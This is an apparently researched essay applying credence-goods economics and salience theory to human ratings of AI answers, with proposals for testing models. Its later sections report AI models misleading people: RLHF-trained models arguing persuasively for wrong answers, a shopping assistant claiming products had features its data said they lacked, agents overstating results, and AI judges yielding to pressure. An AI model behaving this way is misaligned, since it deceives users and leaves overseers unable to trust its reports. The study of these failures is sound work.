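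Schneider's full study covered 91 visits and added a missing tail-light to the planted faults. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods – a Survey of Recent Lab and Field Experiments*, report that mechanics missed at least one fault in about 80 per cent of visits and did completely unnecessary repairs in about 30 per cent. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, report that more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. Both figures for unnecessary repairs can be right if the first is a share of visits and the second a share of repairs, since some visits may have led to no repair.

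Charging for work not done was much rarer. Rasch and Waibel (2015), in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, report that Schneider found it in three of 51 visits, at an average of $32. Their own study used tests by the German Automobile Association, a motoring club, whose experts planted five faults in members' cars that were due for inspection, including a loose exhaust and a dead number-plate lamp. Six of the 134 garages (4.5 per cent) charged for more repairs than they had made. This is a minimum, because the count excludes garages that did a repair and billed too much for it.

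The German garages found 4.2 of the five faults on average, a far better record than Schneider's mechanics had. All five were on the carmakers' inspection checklists, which probably explains much of the difference.

Rasch and Waibel then looked at what distinguished the six garages from the rest:

| | Six garages that overcharged | 128 that did not |
|---|---|---|
| More competitors than the median within 10 km | 17 per cent | 52 per cent |
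| Debts greater than assets | 50 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Less than 1.5 km from a motorway | 50 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Planted faults found, out of five | 3.0 | 4.3 |

Rasch and Waibel argue that nearby rivals make a second opinion easier to get, that a garage close to bankruptcy has less future business to lose, and that a garage beside a motorway gets more customers who will never return. But six cases are very few for testing several explanations at once. The last row also casts some doubt on whether all six garages were dishonest, because a garage careless enough to miss two planted faults may be careless with its invoices too. Rasch and Waibel acknowledge that they had to assume garages knew what they were billing for.

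### Taxis in Athens

*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) tested whether drivers treat passengers differently depending on how much the passengers seem to know. Three researchers at a time took separate taxis from the same stand to the same destination. The first named the destination in Greek and said nothing else. The second also spoke Greek, but asked whether the driver knew the place and explained that he wasn't familiar with the city. The third said the same in English. Each carried a GPS logger, so the researchers could measure detours and calculate the correct fare for the route the driver took.

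In 348 rides, drivers took newcomers on detours about twice as long as those for apparent locals, whether the newcomers spoke Greek or English. But drivers overcharged 23 per cent of English speakers and only 6 per cent of Greek speakers, Kerschbamer and Sutter report. Fares are the same all over Greece, so a Greek visitor to Athens may not know the streets but probably knows the tariff. The drivers seem to have cheated passengers mainly on what the passengers couldn't check.

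Dislike of foreigners can't explain the detours, since Greek newcomers got them too. It might explain some of the overcharging, because only the foreigners seemed not to know the tariff, so the two explanations can't be separated. Overcharged passengers paid only about €3 too much, and detours cost less than €1 on average. More than three-quarters of the foreigners paid the correct fare for their route, although the driver had no reason to expect to see them again.

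### When someone else pays

A second experiment in Athens, with 400 rides, varied whether the passenger would bear the cost. Every passenger claimed not to know the city and asked for a receipt, but some added that their employer would reimburse them. Drivers overcharged 37 per cent of these passengers and 20 per cent of the others, but detours did not differ between the groups. Economists call people's carelessness about costs that others bear "moral hazard". In *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter attribute the extra overcharging to drivers expecting this carelessness and taking advantage of it. A longer route would still have wasted the passenger's time, which may be why the drivers inflated the bill instead.

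Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter found a larger effect in Austrian computer repair shops in 2016. They disabled a memory module in otherwise working computers, which produced an unambiguous error message. They then took the computers to 61 shops, about a quarter of those in the country. In one condition the customer asked for a bill, and in the other he also said he needed it for his insurance. Mentioning insurance raised the average price from €70 to €129.

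After each repair, the university's computer department checked the shop's work. Shops replaced working parts only when the customer mentioned insurance, and this accounted for about a third of the increase. The other two-thirds, some €40, came from charging for about an extra half hour of work. Kerschbamer and Sutter consider it unlikely that shops spent that time looking for further faults, because the repair takes only 10 to 15 minutes and most shops already bill by the half hour.

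A doctor may prescribe a more expensive drug to an insured patient because it is better and the patient can now afford it. A 2014 experiment in China separated this motive from profit. The experimenter, a different Lu from the one who studied nursing homes, varied whether the doctor heard that the patient was insured and whether the patient would buy the drugs from the doctor or elsewhere. Doctors who expected a share of the spending wrote prescriptions that were 43 per cent more expensive for insured patients than for uninsured ones. Concern for the patient's budget can't explain the difference, because doctors who expected nothing from the sale didn't prescribe more expensive drugs to insured patients.

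### Dentists and doctors

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent the same patient, who needed no treatment, to 180 dentists in Switzerland. Fifty, or 28 per cent, recommended treatment anyway. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, the rate was significantly higher when the patient appeared to be of low socio-economic status. Some dentists may sincerely have seen a problem, but the patient's teeth were the same whatever his apparent status. Dentists may have taken low status as a sign that he knew less or was less likely to complain. The Athens drivers, by contrast, did not seem to respond to passengers' apparent income.

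Researchers can't plant an illness in a patient, so much of the other medical evidence comes from records. American obstetricians performed more caesarean sections when the extra fee for doing one instead of a natural birth was larger, although the fees had nothing to do with medical need. The chance of a caesarean also depended on whether the mother had a doctor or a lawyer in her family. A doctor can question the recommendation, and a lawyer can sue over a bad one. Another study found that people with a doctor in the family were substantially less likely to have surgery. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiments because doctors' relatives may differ from other patients in their health or preferences.

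In Japan, some doctors are allowed to sell the drugs they prescribe and others are not. Iizuka found that doctors who sold drugs favoured those with higher mark-ups, while doctors who only prescribed did not respond to mark-ups. American doctors who bought their own MRI scanners, and could then bill for the scans, ordered many more scans.

### When a little knowledge helps

Customers who seem informed often do better, but the result depends on what they seem to know. Patients in China who showed some knowledge of antibiotics were less likely to be prescribed them. Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer found in *Repairing the Damage* that repair shops quoted higher prices to callers who said they expected a higher price.

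A customer's own diagnosis is less useful. In a German experiment on computer repairs, some customers didn't suggest a fault, some guessed correctly and some guessed wrongly. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that a correct guess did not change the price and a wrong one doubled it. They conclude that customers who aren't certain of the fault should not suggest one. The higher price may not have been fraud, because a shop may have replaced the part the customer blamed. Guessing the fault correctly doesn't help a customer check the bill, whereas knowing the tariff helps a taxi passenger check the fare.

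### Spare time, repeat business and reviews

The garages in Schneider's study were more likely to recommend a repair when they had more free capacity. Idle mechanics have a reason to create work, but they also have more time to find real faults. Dulleck and Kerschbamer quote an older, similarly ambiguous result from the health economist Victor Fuchs, who found about 3 per cent more operations where there were 10 per cent more surgeons per head.

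Concern for reputation changed garages' behavior less than Schneider had expected. On some visits he put moving boxes in the back of the car and said he was leaving town, and on others he gave a nearby address and said he was looking for a regular mechanic. The quality of diagnosis, the recommendations and the repair prices were the same in both cases. Only the diagnostic fee differed, averaging $37.70 when he seemed likely to return and $59.75 when he said he was leaving. One interpretation is that the prospect of repeat business improved only what customers could compare between garages, which includes the fee but not the quality of the diagnosis, since a missed coolant leak may not show up for months.

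Customers reward what they can see. Hubbard's *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2002) found that Californian drivers were 30 per cent more likely to return to an emissions tester that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. The drivers' choices gave testers a strong incentive to pass cars rather than to test them accurately.

Online reviews could spread one customer's experience to many others. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* notes that reliable ratings might guide people to trustworthy sellers, but that few researchers had measured whether such technologies lead to better service or less overcharging. A reviewer can report the price, the manners of the staff and whether the computer now works, but detecting a charge for half an hour of work that was never done requires inspecting the machine and the bill, as the Austrian researchers did.

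### Telling mistakes from dishonesty

The overall rate of bad service in an audit includes both incompetence and fraud. Schneider's mechanics had no obvious reason to hide a loose cable that they could have charged to tighten, so many of the missed faults were probably honest mistakes. Uncertain diagnoses cause harm even without cheating. In a laboratory market described in *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023), sellers provided the right service less often when their diagnoses were less accurate.

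Comparing customers is more informative than the overall rate of overcharging. A repairer's skill doesn't depend on whether the customer mentions insurance, so if shops receive the same faulty computer and are randomly assigned to hear about insurance or not, a difference in their bills should reflect their response to that remark. Athens taxi drivers presumably made no more arithmetic mistakes when passengers spoke English, so mistakes can explain at most the overcharging common to all passengers, not the extra 17 percentage points for foreigners.

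Choosing an easy fault also helps distinguish dishonesty from honest mistakes. The error message on the Austrian computers made the fault hard to misdiagnose honestly, yet three of the 61 shops said the machine was beyond repair. The direction of billing errors also helps, because a careless bookkeeper should sometimes forget to charge for a repair as well as charge for one that was never done. Rasch and Waibel could not use this test because their data didn't distinguish faults the garage missed from faults it fixed but forgot to bill.

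### A model with no income

The audits covered only human experts, so applying their results to AI is an inference. An AI model has no income at stake, so it can show the same patterns only if training happens to reward them or if it has learned them from text written by people.

The customer's apparent knowledge is the most promising candidate. If users rate the answers to their own questions, a physiotherapist who asks about a sore knee will mark down an answer that leaves out strengthening exercises, but a patient who asks won't notice the omission. The two also word their questions differently, so training could favour complete answers to questions that sound expert and tidy but incomplete answers to the rest.

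In the earlier example of polish and accuracy, suppose half of the users are experts who give accuracy its full weight in their ratings, and the other half give it half weight. If the model can't tell them apart, the average weight of 0.75 applies to everyone, and accuracy gets 3.6 of the ten units of effort. If it can tell them apart, accuracy gets 5 units for the experts and 2 for the others. Users who know little are therefore better off if the model can't tell. Similarly, Kerschbamer and Sutter advise taxi passengers to name their destination and not to mention that they are new in town.

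This prediction is weaker for models trained on paid raters' judgments. If the same rater judges the answers to both questions, the user's apparent knowledge is no guide to what the rater will notice.

The other predictors fit less well. Like insured customers, raters don't pay for the computation an answer uses, which could encourage needless work in general. But nothing in their ratings would teach a model to do more of it when a user says an employer is paying. Spare capacity might correspond to an unused allowance of words or computation. Repeat business has no clear counterpart when a rater scores each answer separately, although the Californian drivers suggest a risk that users who come back for good news may train a model to give it.

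A researcher could test for these patterns by changing one detail of a request and keeping the problem the same:

| Detail to change | Problem to keep the same | Result that would match the markets |
|---|---|---|
| The user claims to be a physiotherapist, or to know nothing about knees | The symptoms | More omissions or false statements for the lay user |
| The user's employer pays for the model, or the user does | A small programming fault | More needless changes, or more claims of work not done, when the employer pays |
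| The model has a large or a small allowance of computation | A small programming fault | More needless changes with the large allowance |
| The user suggests a wrong cause, or none | The symptoms | Advice that treats the wrong cause |

In the first test, some differences between the answers would be appropriate, because a lay reader may need plainer words and a stronger suggestion to see a doctor. An expert grader who doesn't know which user asked should therefore count only what both users need, such as the exercises and the warning signs. The Athens experiment also suggests testing the effects of knowledge and background separately. Adding a physiotherapist who writes in imperfect English would help show whether the model responds to what the user knows or to how the user writes.

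Running the same test before and after feedback training would show whether that training caused the difference, since a model could have learned to talk down to beginners from its pretraining data. If the trained model gives the exercises to the physiotherapist but not to the patient, it doesn't lack the knowledge. If it leaves them out for both, comparing the two answers won't reveal the omission, just as comparing passengers would miss a driver who overcharges everyone. To detect that, the researcher needs a question with a known right answer that the model can give when asked directly, which is the equivalent of a planted fault.

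## Salience and the differences a rater notices

A passenger who knows the taxi tariff can still overpay if he doesn't look at the meter. The shoppers in the sales-tax experiment made a similar mistake. Most of them knew about the tax but chose by the posted price. A rater comparing two AI answers may also notice two differences between them but give one too much weight. Economists have proposed rules for predicting which difference will get too much weight.

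### Wine in a shop and in a restaurant

*Salience and Consumer Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2013) begins with a shopper who thinks a French wine is 50 per cent better than an Australian one. In a shop, where the French wine costs $20 and the Australian $10, she buys the Australian. In a restaurant, where they cost $60 and $50, she orders the French. The price difference is $10 in both places, but it looks small beside the restaurant's higher prices.

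They measure how much an attribute of a product stands out by

$$\sigma(a, \bar{a}) = \frac{|a - \bar{a}|}{a + \bar{a}}$$

where *a* is the product's level of the attribute and $\bar{a}$ is the average across the options. Salience increases as a product moves away from the average, and decreases if every option goes up by the same amount. If the French wine is worth $30 to the shopper and the Australian $20, the salience of the French wine's quality is 5/55, or 0.09, in both places. The salience of its price is 5/35, or 0.14, in the shop, but only 5/115, or 0.04, in the restaurant.

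For each product, the buyer ranks the attributes by salience and distorts their weights accordingly. The more salient of two attributes gets a weight of $2/(1+d)$ and the other gets $2d/(1+d)$, where *d* lies between zero and one. At *d* = 1 there is no distortion, and as *d* approaches zero the buyer considers only the more salient attribute. Because the weights depend only on the ranking, an attribute that is even slightly more salient than the other gets all of the extra weight.

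### An answer that looks better than it is

Bordalo and colleagues developed the model mainly for quality and price, so applying it to raters is an inference. That inference assumes raters weigh two attributes of an answer the way shoppers weigh quality against price.

Suppose answer A scores 6 for presentation and 7 for accuracy, and answer B scores 3 and 11. B is better, by 14 to 13. The averages are 4.5 for presentation and 9 for accuracy, which gives these values of salience:

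| | Presentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.5/10.5 = 0.14 | 2/16 = 0.13 |
| Answer B | 1.5/7.5 = 0.20 | 2/20 = 0.10 |

Presentation is more salient for both answers. If *d* is 0.5, the weights are 4/3 and 2/3, and the rater values the answers at

$$A: \tfrac{4}{3}(6) + \tfrac{2}{3}(7) \approx 12.7 \qquad\qquad B: \tfrac{4}{3}(3) + \tfrac{2}{3}(11) \approx 11.3$$

The rater therefore picks A, and would for any *d* below 0.75. The accuracy gap is larger, 4 points against 3, but smaller relative to the average level of accuracy.

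Small changes to the example can reverse the choice. B is the better answer in every row below, and *d* stays at 0.5.

| Change to the example | Perceived value of A | Perceived value of B | Rater picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 11.3 | A |
| A scores 8 for presentation and 3 for accuracy | 9.3 | 11.3 | B |
| Both answers lose 6 points of accuracy | 5.3 | 8.7 | B |
| The rater also sees a third answer, scoring 5 and 1 | 12.7 | 16.7 | B |

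In the second row, A loses so much accuracy that inaccuracy becomes its most salient feature. Bordalo and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about products with several qualities. An unusually roomy back seat can help sell a car, but not if the boot is tiny, so producers "specialize a little, rarely a lot". Feedback training should likewise be more likely to trade away a little accuracy than a lot.

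The third row keeps the 4-point gap in accuracy but lowers both answers' accuracy, which makes the gap more noticeable. As models become more accurate, raters may therefore pay less attention to the remaining differences in accuracy, unless presentation improves as much and its differences also become less noticeable. In the last row, a plainly wrong third answer lowers the average accuracy and makes B's accuracy stand out. Bordalo and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why adding an overpriced wine to a list can lead people to buy the middle-priced one.

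The model assumes that the rater can see both scores. It doesn't explain why a rater with no medical training overlooks the missing exercises in the advice about a sore knee, since that rater doesn't know there is anything to weigh. In the earlier example of polish and accuracy, the score counted a fixed fraction *w* of accuracy's value. If salience matters, that fraction changes with the answers a rater compares.

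### When one big difference beats several small ones

A rival theory predicts the opposite choice between answers A and B. In *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice*, Kőszegi and Szeidl assume that people give more weight to an attribute the more the options differ on it, and that this weight is the same for every option. The attribute's average level doesn't affect its weight. The two answers differ by 3 points on presentation and by 4 on accuracy, so accuracy gets more weight and the rater correctly picks B.

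In Kőszegi and Szeidl's model, buyers make mistakes when one option has a single large advantage and the other has several small ones. Suppose B's 4 points of accuracy come from four separate facts, each worth one point, and the rater treats each fact as its own attribute. If each difference is weighted by its size, A's 3-point advantage in presentation counts as 3 × 3 = 9, while B's four advantages count as 1 each, or 4 in total, so the rater picks A. On this theory, several small errors would lower an answer's rating less than one large error of the same total importance, and telling raters the total number of errors might help.

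The prediction therefore depends on whether accuracy counts as one attribute or four, which the theory can't determine. Kőszegi and Szeidl acknowledge that the list of attributes has to come from outside the theory. Bordalo and colleagues' model also needs a list supplied from outside.

In *Demand Shifts Due to Salience Effects*, Dertwinkel-Kalt, Köhler and colleagues (2017) tested the salience model with a laboratory experiment in which people bought fast or slow internet access. Some participants faced low prices, and others faced prices that were higher by the same amount for both speeds. Both groups had been told what prices to expect in an email a few days earlier. As the model predicts, significantly more people bought the fast connection when both prices were high. A third group, told that prices might be low or high, then faced the high prices and bought the fast connection less often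 than people who had expected them. This also fits the model, because a surprising price stands out. An earlier field experiment with bagels, however, found no significant shift in demand when prices rose.

Evidence on focusing is mixed too. Somerville (2022), in *Range‐Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, varied the prices of better and worse versions of several products and found that a wider range of prices made a given price difference matter less, the opposite of what Kőszegi and Szeidl predict.

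Complexity may explain the conflict. In *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,600 people to rank four work contracts. Two contracts stayed the same, one offering £2.20 for 9 counting tasks and the other £2.70 for 12. The other two widened either the range of pay or the range of work. In some versions, every contract included two more kinds of task. Bondi and colleagues later repeated the simple version with a small bonus for deciding within 30 seconds.

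| Version | Chose the better-paid contract, wide range of work | Chose the better-paid contract, wide range of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and one kind of task | 52 per cent | 53 per cent |
| Pay and three kinds of task | 57 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Pay and one kind of task, with time pressure | 41 per cent | 50 per cent |

In the experiment by Bondi and colleagues, a wide range of pay led people to give pay more weight only when the contracts were complicated or time was short. Both conditions are usually present when people rate AI answers, because the answers differ in many ways at once and workers paid per example have a reason to hurry. The experiment supports the general idea that large differences attract attention, but not the salience model's exact formula, which predicts no effect here because average pay and average work were kept unchanged.

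### Close pairs and hidden differences

If raters notice some differences more than others, the records of their choices become hard to interpret. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies this problem by adding two terms to the Bradley-Terry formula. In that formula, the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the better answer is simply the difference in score. Xing replaces it with

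$$\text{log-odds} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the rater would find after thinking everything through. The attention multiplier $\beta$ measures how much of this difference affects the choice. The default $\eta$ covers influences that don't depend on value, such as a preference for familiar formats or for whichever answer comes first.

Suppose there is no default and 55 per cent of raters prefer one answer, which is a log-odds of 0.2. The answers may differ in value by 0.2 and have the rater's full attention, so the pair is hard to judge because it is close. Or they may differ by 4, with a multiplier of 0.05, so the pair is hard to judge because the difference is hidden. In both cases, the ordinary formula gives the two answers nearly equal scores. For the sore knee, it would score an answer with the exercises about the same as one without them.

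More labels make the estimate of 55 per cent more precise, but the developer can learn only the product $\beta\Delta$ from them, and so can't tell which kind of pair it is. If raters also have a default preference for lists that contributes −0.5 to the log-odds, only about 43 per cent will pick the better answer, and more labels will make the developer more confident of the wrong conclusion.

Even in the best case, where there is no default and the developer knows the multiplier, inattention is expensive. Suppose the developer wants to know which of two answers is better, and the gap between them has size $\delta$. The number of labels needed grows in proportion to

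$$\frac{1}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

Xing also derives a minimum. To keep the chance of a wrong conclusion at 5 per cent or less, the developer needs at least $3.24/(\beta^2\delta^2)$ labels. For a gap of 1, that gives:

| Attention multiplier | Minimum number of labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 324 |
| 0.01 | 32,400 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

Lambert estimates that a human judgment costs a dollar or more, so the judgments in the third row would cost over $32,000 for a single pair. Developers can pool many similar pairs instead of asking about one repeatedly, but pooling doesn't help if raters miss the same thing in all of them.

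If raters split evenly on a pair because none of them noticed the difference, extra labels on that pair will be random. A developer may be tempted to request them because one more label is usually most informative where raters are evenly split. Xing recommends being especially suspicious of near-even splits on questions that bear on safety.

### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

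If raters pay equally little attention to every pair, the scores shrink but keep their order. Problems arise when attention differs between pairs. In an example from Xing, answers X, Y and Z have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and in each pair most raters pick the better answer. The table uses one set of numbers that fits this example. Its last column gives the majorities that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores imply when raters see each pair equally often.

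| Pair | True gap | Attention multiplier | Raters who pick the better answer | Share implied by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1 | 0.2 | 55 per cent | 47 per cent |
| X and Z | 2 | 0.1 | 55 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Y and Z | 1 | 1.0 | 73 per cent | 65 per cent |

The fitted scores are about 0.52 for X, 0.63 for Y and 0 for Z, so the reward model ranks Y first although most raters preferred X. This could happen if X were dense and hard to compare with the others, while Y and Z were easy to read and Z contained an obvious mistake. Y's score rises because it clearly beats Z, and X's score rises little from advantages that raters barely noticed.

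The formula fails here because it requires log-odds to add up. If X beats Y by 0.2 and Y beats Z by 1.0, X should beat Z by 1.2, but it wins by only 0.2. No set of scores can reproduce all three results, so the fitted scores are a compromise that depends on how often raters see each pair. With these numbers, and with the other two pairs seen equally often, X would come first only if comparisons of X with Y made up roughly half the data or more. More labels in the original proportions would give the same wrong order.

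### The test on Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for cyclic results, which no single score per model could produce, in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. After removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. About 4.2 per cent of the variation in the results was cyclic. Chance alone would have produced a cyclic share of 2.5 per cent on average, and would have produced one as high as the observed share less than 1 per cent of the time.

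The test rejects the idea that one score per model explains all the votes, but the misfit is tiny. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. Cycles can also arise without inattention, because the votes combine many people and many kinds of question. One model may beat another on code but lose to it on poetry.

The test can detect uneven attention but not a bias that all voters share, so a small misfit doesn't show that the scores account for hidden qualities. If voters never notice a certain kind of error, or give every answer the same small bonus for each extra word, the results can add up perfectly and the scores will still be wrong.

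Xing suggests recording how long raters take to choose, citing an older experiment in which 25 people made almost 32,000 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest, so response times helped indicate the size of the gap, which a single choice did not. But these people knew what to look for. A rater who doesn't know that exercises matter for a sore knee may choose quickly because one answer has a better layout, or slowly because the answers seem equal, and neither time would reveal that an answer left out the exercises.

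### Length, lists and a confident tone

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes work from 2024 which found that reward models and AI graders built to imitate human judgment favoured longer answers, and that people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. Tone matters most where the rater can't check the facts, because it is then one of the few signs of reliability available.

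Chen and colleagues measured such preferences in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. They compared answers to the same question and controlled for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows how the rating changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

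| Feature of the answer | Change in rating, in points |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 |
| Similarity in meaning to the question | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Coherence | +1.6 |
| Words of caution | +0.1 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.1 |

Longer answers also struck people as more factual and informative. The density of numbers and names had almost no such effect. The researchers used this density as a rough measure of factual content and didn't check whether any of the facts were correct.

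The preference for longer answers may have been reasonable. Half of the answers had 57 words or fewer, and about a quarter of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, while only 7 per cent asked for a shorter one. A preference for 80 words over 50 doesn't show that people would prefer 800 over 500, and today's models write much longer answers than those in PRISM.

Some leaderboards try to correct for style by adding length and formatting as separate terms in the Bradley-Terry formula, so that a model gets no credit for them. This corrects only for features that somebody has thought to measure. It can't distinguish useful detail from padding, and it gives no information about errors that voters didn't notice.

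Reward models may rely more on length when the labels contain less information. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on an existing set of preferences after randomly reversing some of the labels. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 per cent of them reversed.

### What people say they want

Before rating anything, the participants in PRISM said how much they cared about seven qualities. Helpfulness and factual content scored highest, at about 90 out of 100. Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who cared more about a quality gave it more weight in their ratings.

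Whether participants' stated priorities affected their ratings depended on how the study measured each quality. Priorities made no detectable difference on average when it used features of the text, such as the density of numbers and names for factual content. But when it used other participants' impressions of the model that wrote the answer, people gave higher ratings to models with a good reputation for the quality they cared about. So participants were probably sincere about what they wanted. Someone who values factual answers rewards answers that seem factual, and an answer can seem more factual because it is longer.

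Specific requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. But knowing a person's requests improved predictions of their choices by only 0.13 percentage points, while a better statistical model of raters in general improved them by 1.11 points. Asking raters about their priorities is therefore a poor way to find out which features their ratings reward, and it is better to measure the features directly.

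### Defending a choice one did not make

Raters' explanations can be even less reliable than their priorities. Wu tested 50 people for choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice. Each participant compared 20 pairs of AI answers. On four of these trials, Wu showed participants the answer they had rejected on the next page, under a heading identifying it as their selection, and asked them to explain why it was better.

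Participants failed to detect 91 per cent of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then saw the rejected answer, which confused Lucifer with a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate". Other reasons participants gave matched their original choice, which suggests that some people remembered what they had liked without realising that the text had changed.

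This doesn't mean that 91 per cent of labels are wrong, because the switch came after the choice and didn't affect it. Participants could also no longer see the two answers side by side, and some may have noticed the switch and said nothing. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people described the switch although they hadn't objected to any of their own switches. The experiment is better evidence against relying on raters' written reasons, since a developer who asks for them may get a plausible defence of either answer.

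Replacing people with AI judges changes the problem. Wu calmly told fifteen language models that they had chosen the answer they had in fact rejected, and nine of them almost never accepted this. When Wu instead reported their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91 per cent of the time.

Choice blindness also suggests that some raters may have had no real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often construct a preference when asked for one, from whatever features are salient at that moment. When they removed the least consistent raters from the data they studied, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

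This challenges Xing's assumption that every pair has a true difference in value, which more careful thought would reveal. The assumption is doubtful for a question about political neutrality, where a rater may have no settled view. It is much safer for the question about the sore knee, because whether exercises would help doesn't depend on what the rater thinks. Discarding inconsistent raters may improve the data on political neutrality. But for the sore knee, raters who all overlook the exercises and prefer the tidier answer every time would pass any test of consistency.

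## What feedback-trained models neglect

The economic models and the studies of raters suggest that feedback training will neglect these qualities:

| Quality | Why training should neglect it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Truth about things the user can't yet check | A pleasing false claim scores well until someone discovers it | Strong for small models trained on immediate satisfaction, weaker for commercial ones |
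| Mention of drawbacks and better options | Raters seldom notice what an answer leaves out | Moderate: misleading half-truths became more common after training |
| Correction of the user's mistakes | Raters often prefer agreement | Moderate: training favours agreement on some questions and correction on others |
| Admission of uncertainty | Most tests mark "I don't know" as harshly as a wrong answer | Moderate: the incentive is clear, but one newer model was far better |
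| Accuracy of answers that are hard to check | A persuasive argument can take the place of a correct one | Weak: the main result reversed when other researchers fixed the experiment |
| Readable and secure code | Tests reward code that works, however it is written | Weak for readability; for security, neglect is hard to tell from lack of skill |
| Honest reports of work done | Raters give credit for work they can't see | Weak: agents have overstated their results, but feedback training may not be the cause |

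A model can also do badly at any of these because it never learned to do better. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces some false statements to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before raters are involved. For example, a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't properly learned, because birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The best evidence of neglect therefore compares a model before and after feedback training, because it knows nearly the same things at both points.

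### Persuasion without the passage

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, made this comparison with two models that are very small by today's standards. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. The other model wrote programs. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and they could run it.

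Feedback training made people approve more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0 per cent | 65.1 per cent |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7 per cent | 70.2 per cent |
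| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6 per cent | 47.9 per cent |

The last two columns cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in question difficulty. In the first row, people ended up misjudging 58.5 per cent of all answers, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes in both conditions, so they hadn't become lazier.

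Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the experiment and found that the reward model was never given the passages. It scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers. The model being trained received only the opening of each passage, which was too little to settle the question in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. When they reran the original set-up, this model learned to pick the same letter about 98 per cent of the time. The original paper's first author told them that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either, but those judges had other help checking the arguments.

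Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and they gave the full passages to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Because of the mistake, the experiment tested an extreme case. In terms of the earlier example of polish and accuracy, a reward model without access to the passage gives accuracy a weight of zero, and training did not improve accuracy. Once the reward model could check an argument against the passage, accuracy improved a great deal. Together, the two studies support the idea that training neglects what the judge can't see, but not the stronger claim that ordinary feedback training makes models persuasive at the expense of being right.

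The corrected experiment covered only one of the three versions. The improved model was still wrong 28 per cent of the time, and because no people judged its answers, nobody knows whether people would have found the wrong ones more convincing than before.

### A shopping assistant that knew the answer

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated shopping assistant to test whether a chatbot gives false answers even when it has the right information. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made without concern for whether it is true.

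The customer could see only the prices of three products and asked the assistant about a particular feature, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. The assistant had a table of the products' features. Liang and colleagues varied whether the table listed the cheapest product as having the feature, listed it as lacking the feature, or had no entry. They chose the cheapest product because good news about it would please the customer most. They then compared a model before and after feedback training for immediate user satisfaction.

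| What the table showed about the feature | Assistant said the product had it, before training | Assistant said the product had it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 per cent | 97.8 per cent |
| No information | 20.9 per cent | 84.5 per cent |
| Absent | 11.8 per cent | 67.9 per cent |

The three situations were equally common in the test, so the assistant's table supported about 73 per cent of its favourable claims before training. After training, the table supported only 39 per cent of them, which left customers little reason to believe good news.

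Lack of knowledge can't explain the last row, because the assistant had the correct answer in its instructions. Liang and colleagues also used the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers to estimate what it took to be true. They concluded that training had hardly confused the model about the facts, but had made what it told customers depend less on them.

Economists would call the feature an experience quality, because the customer will discover the truth about it when the television arrives. The rating comes before then. More than 80 per cent of the trained model's answers got the top satisfaction score.

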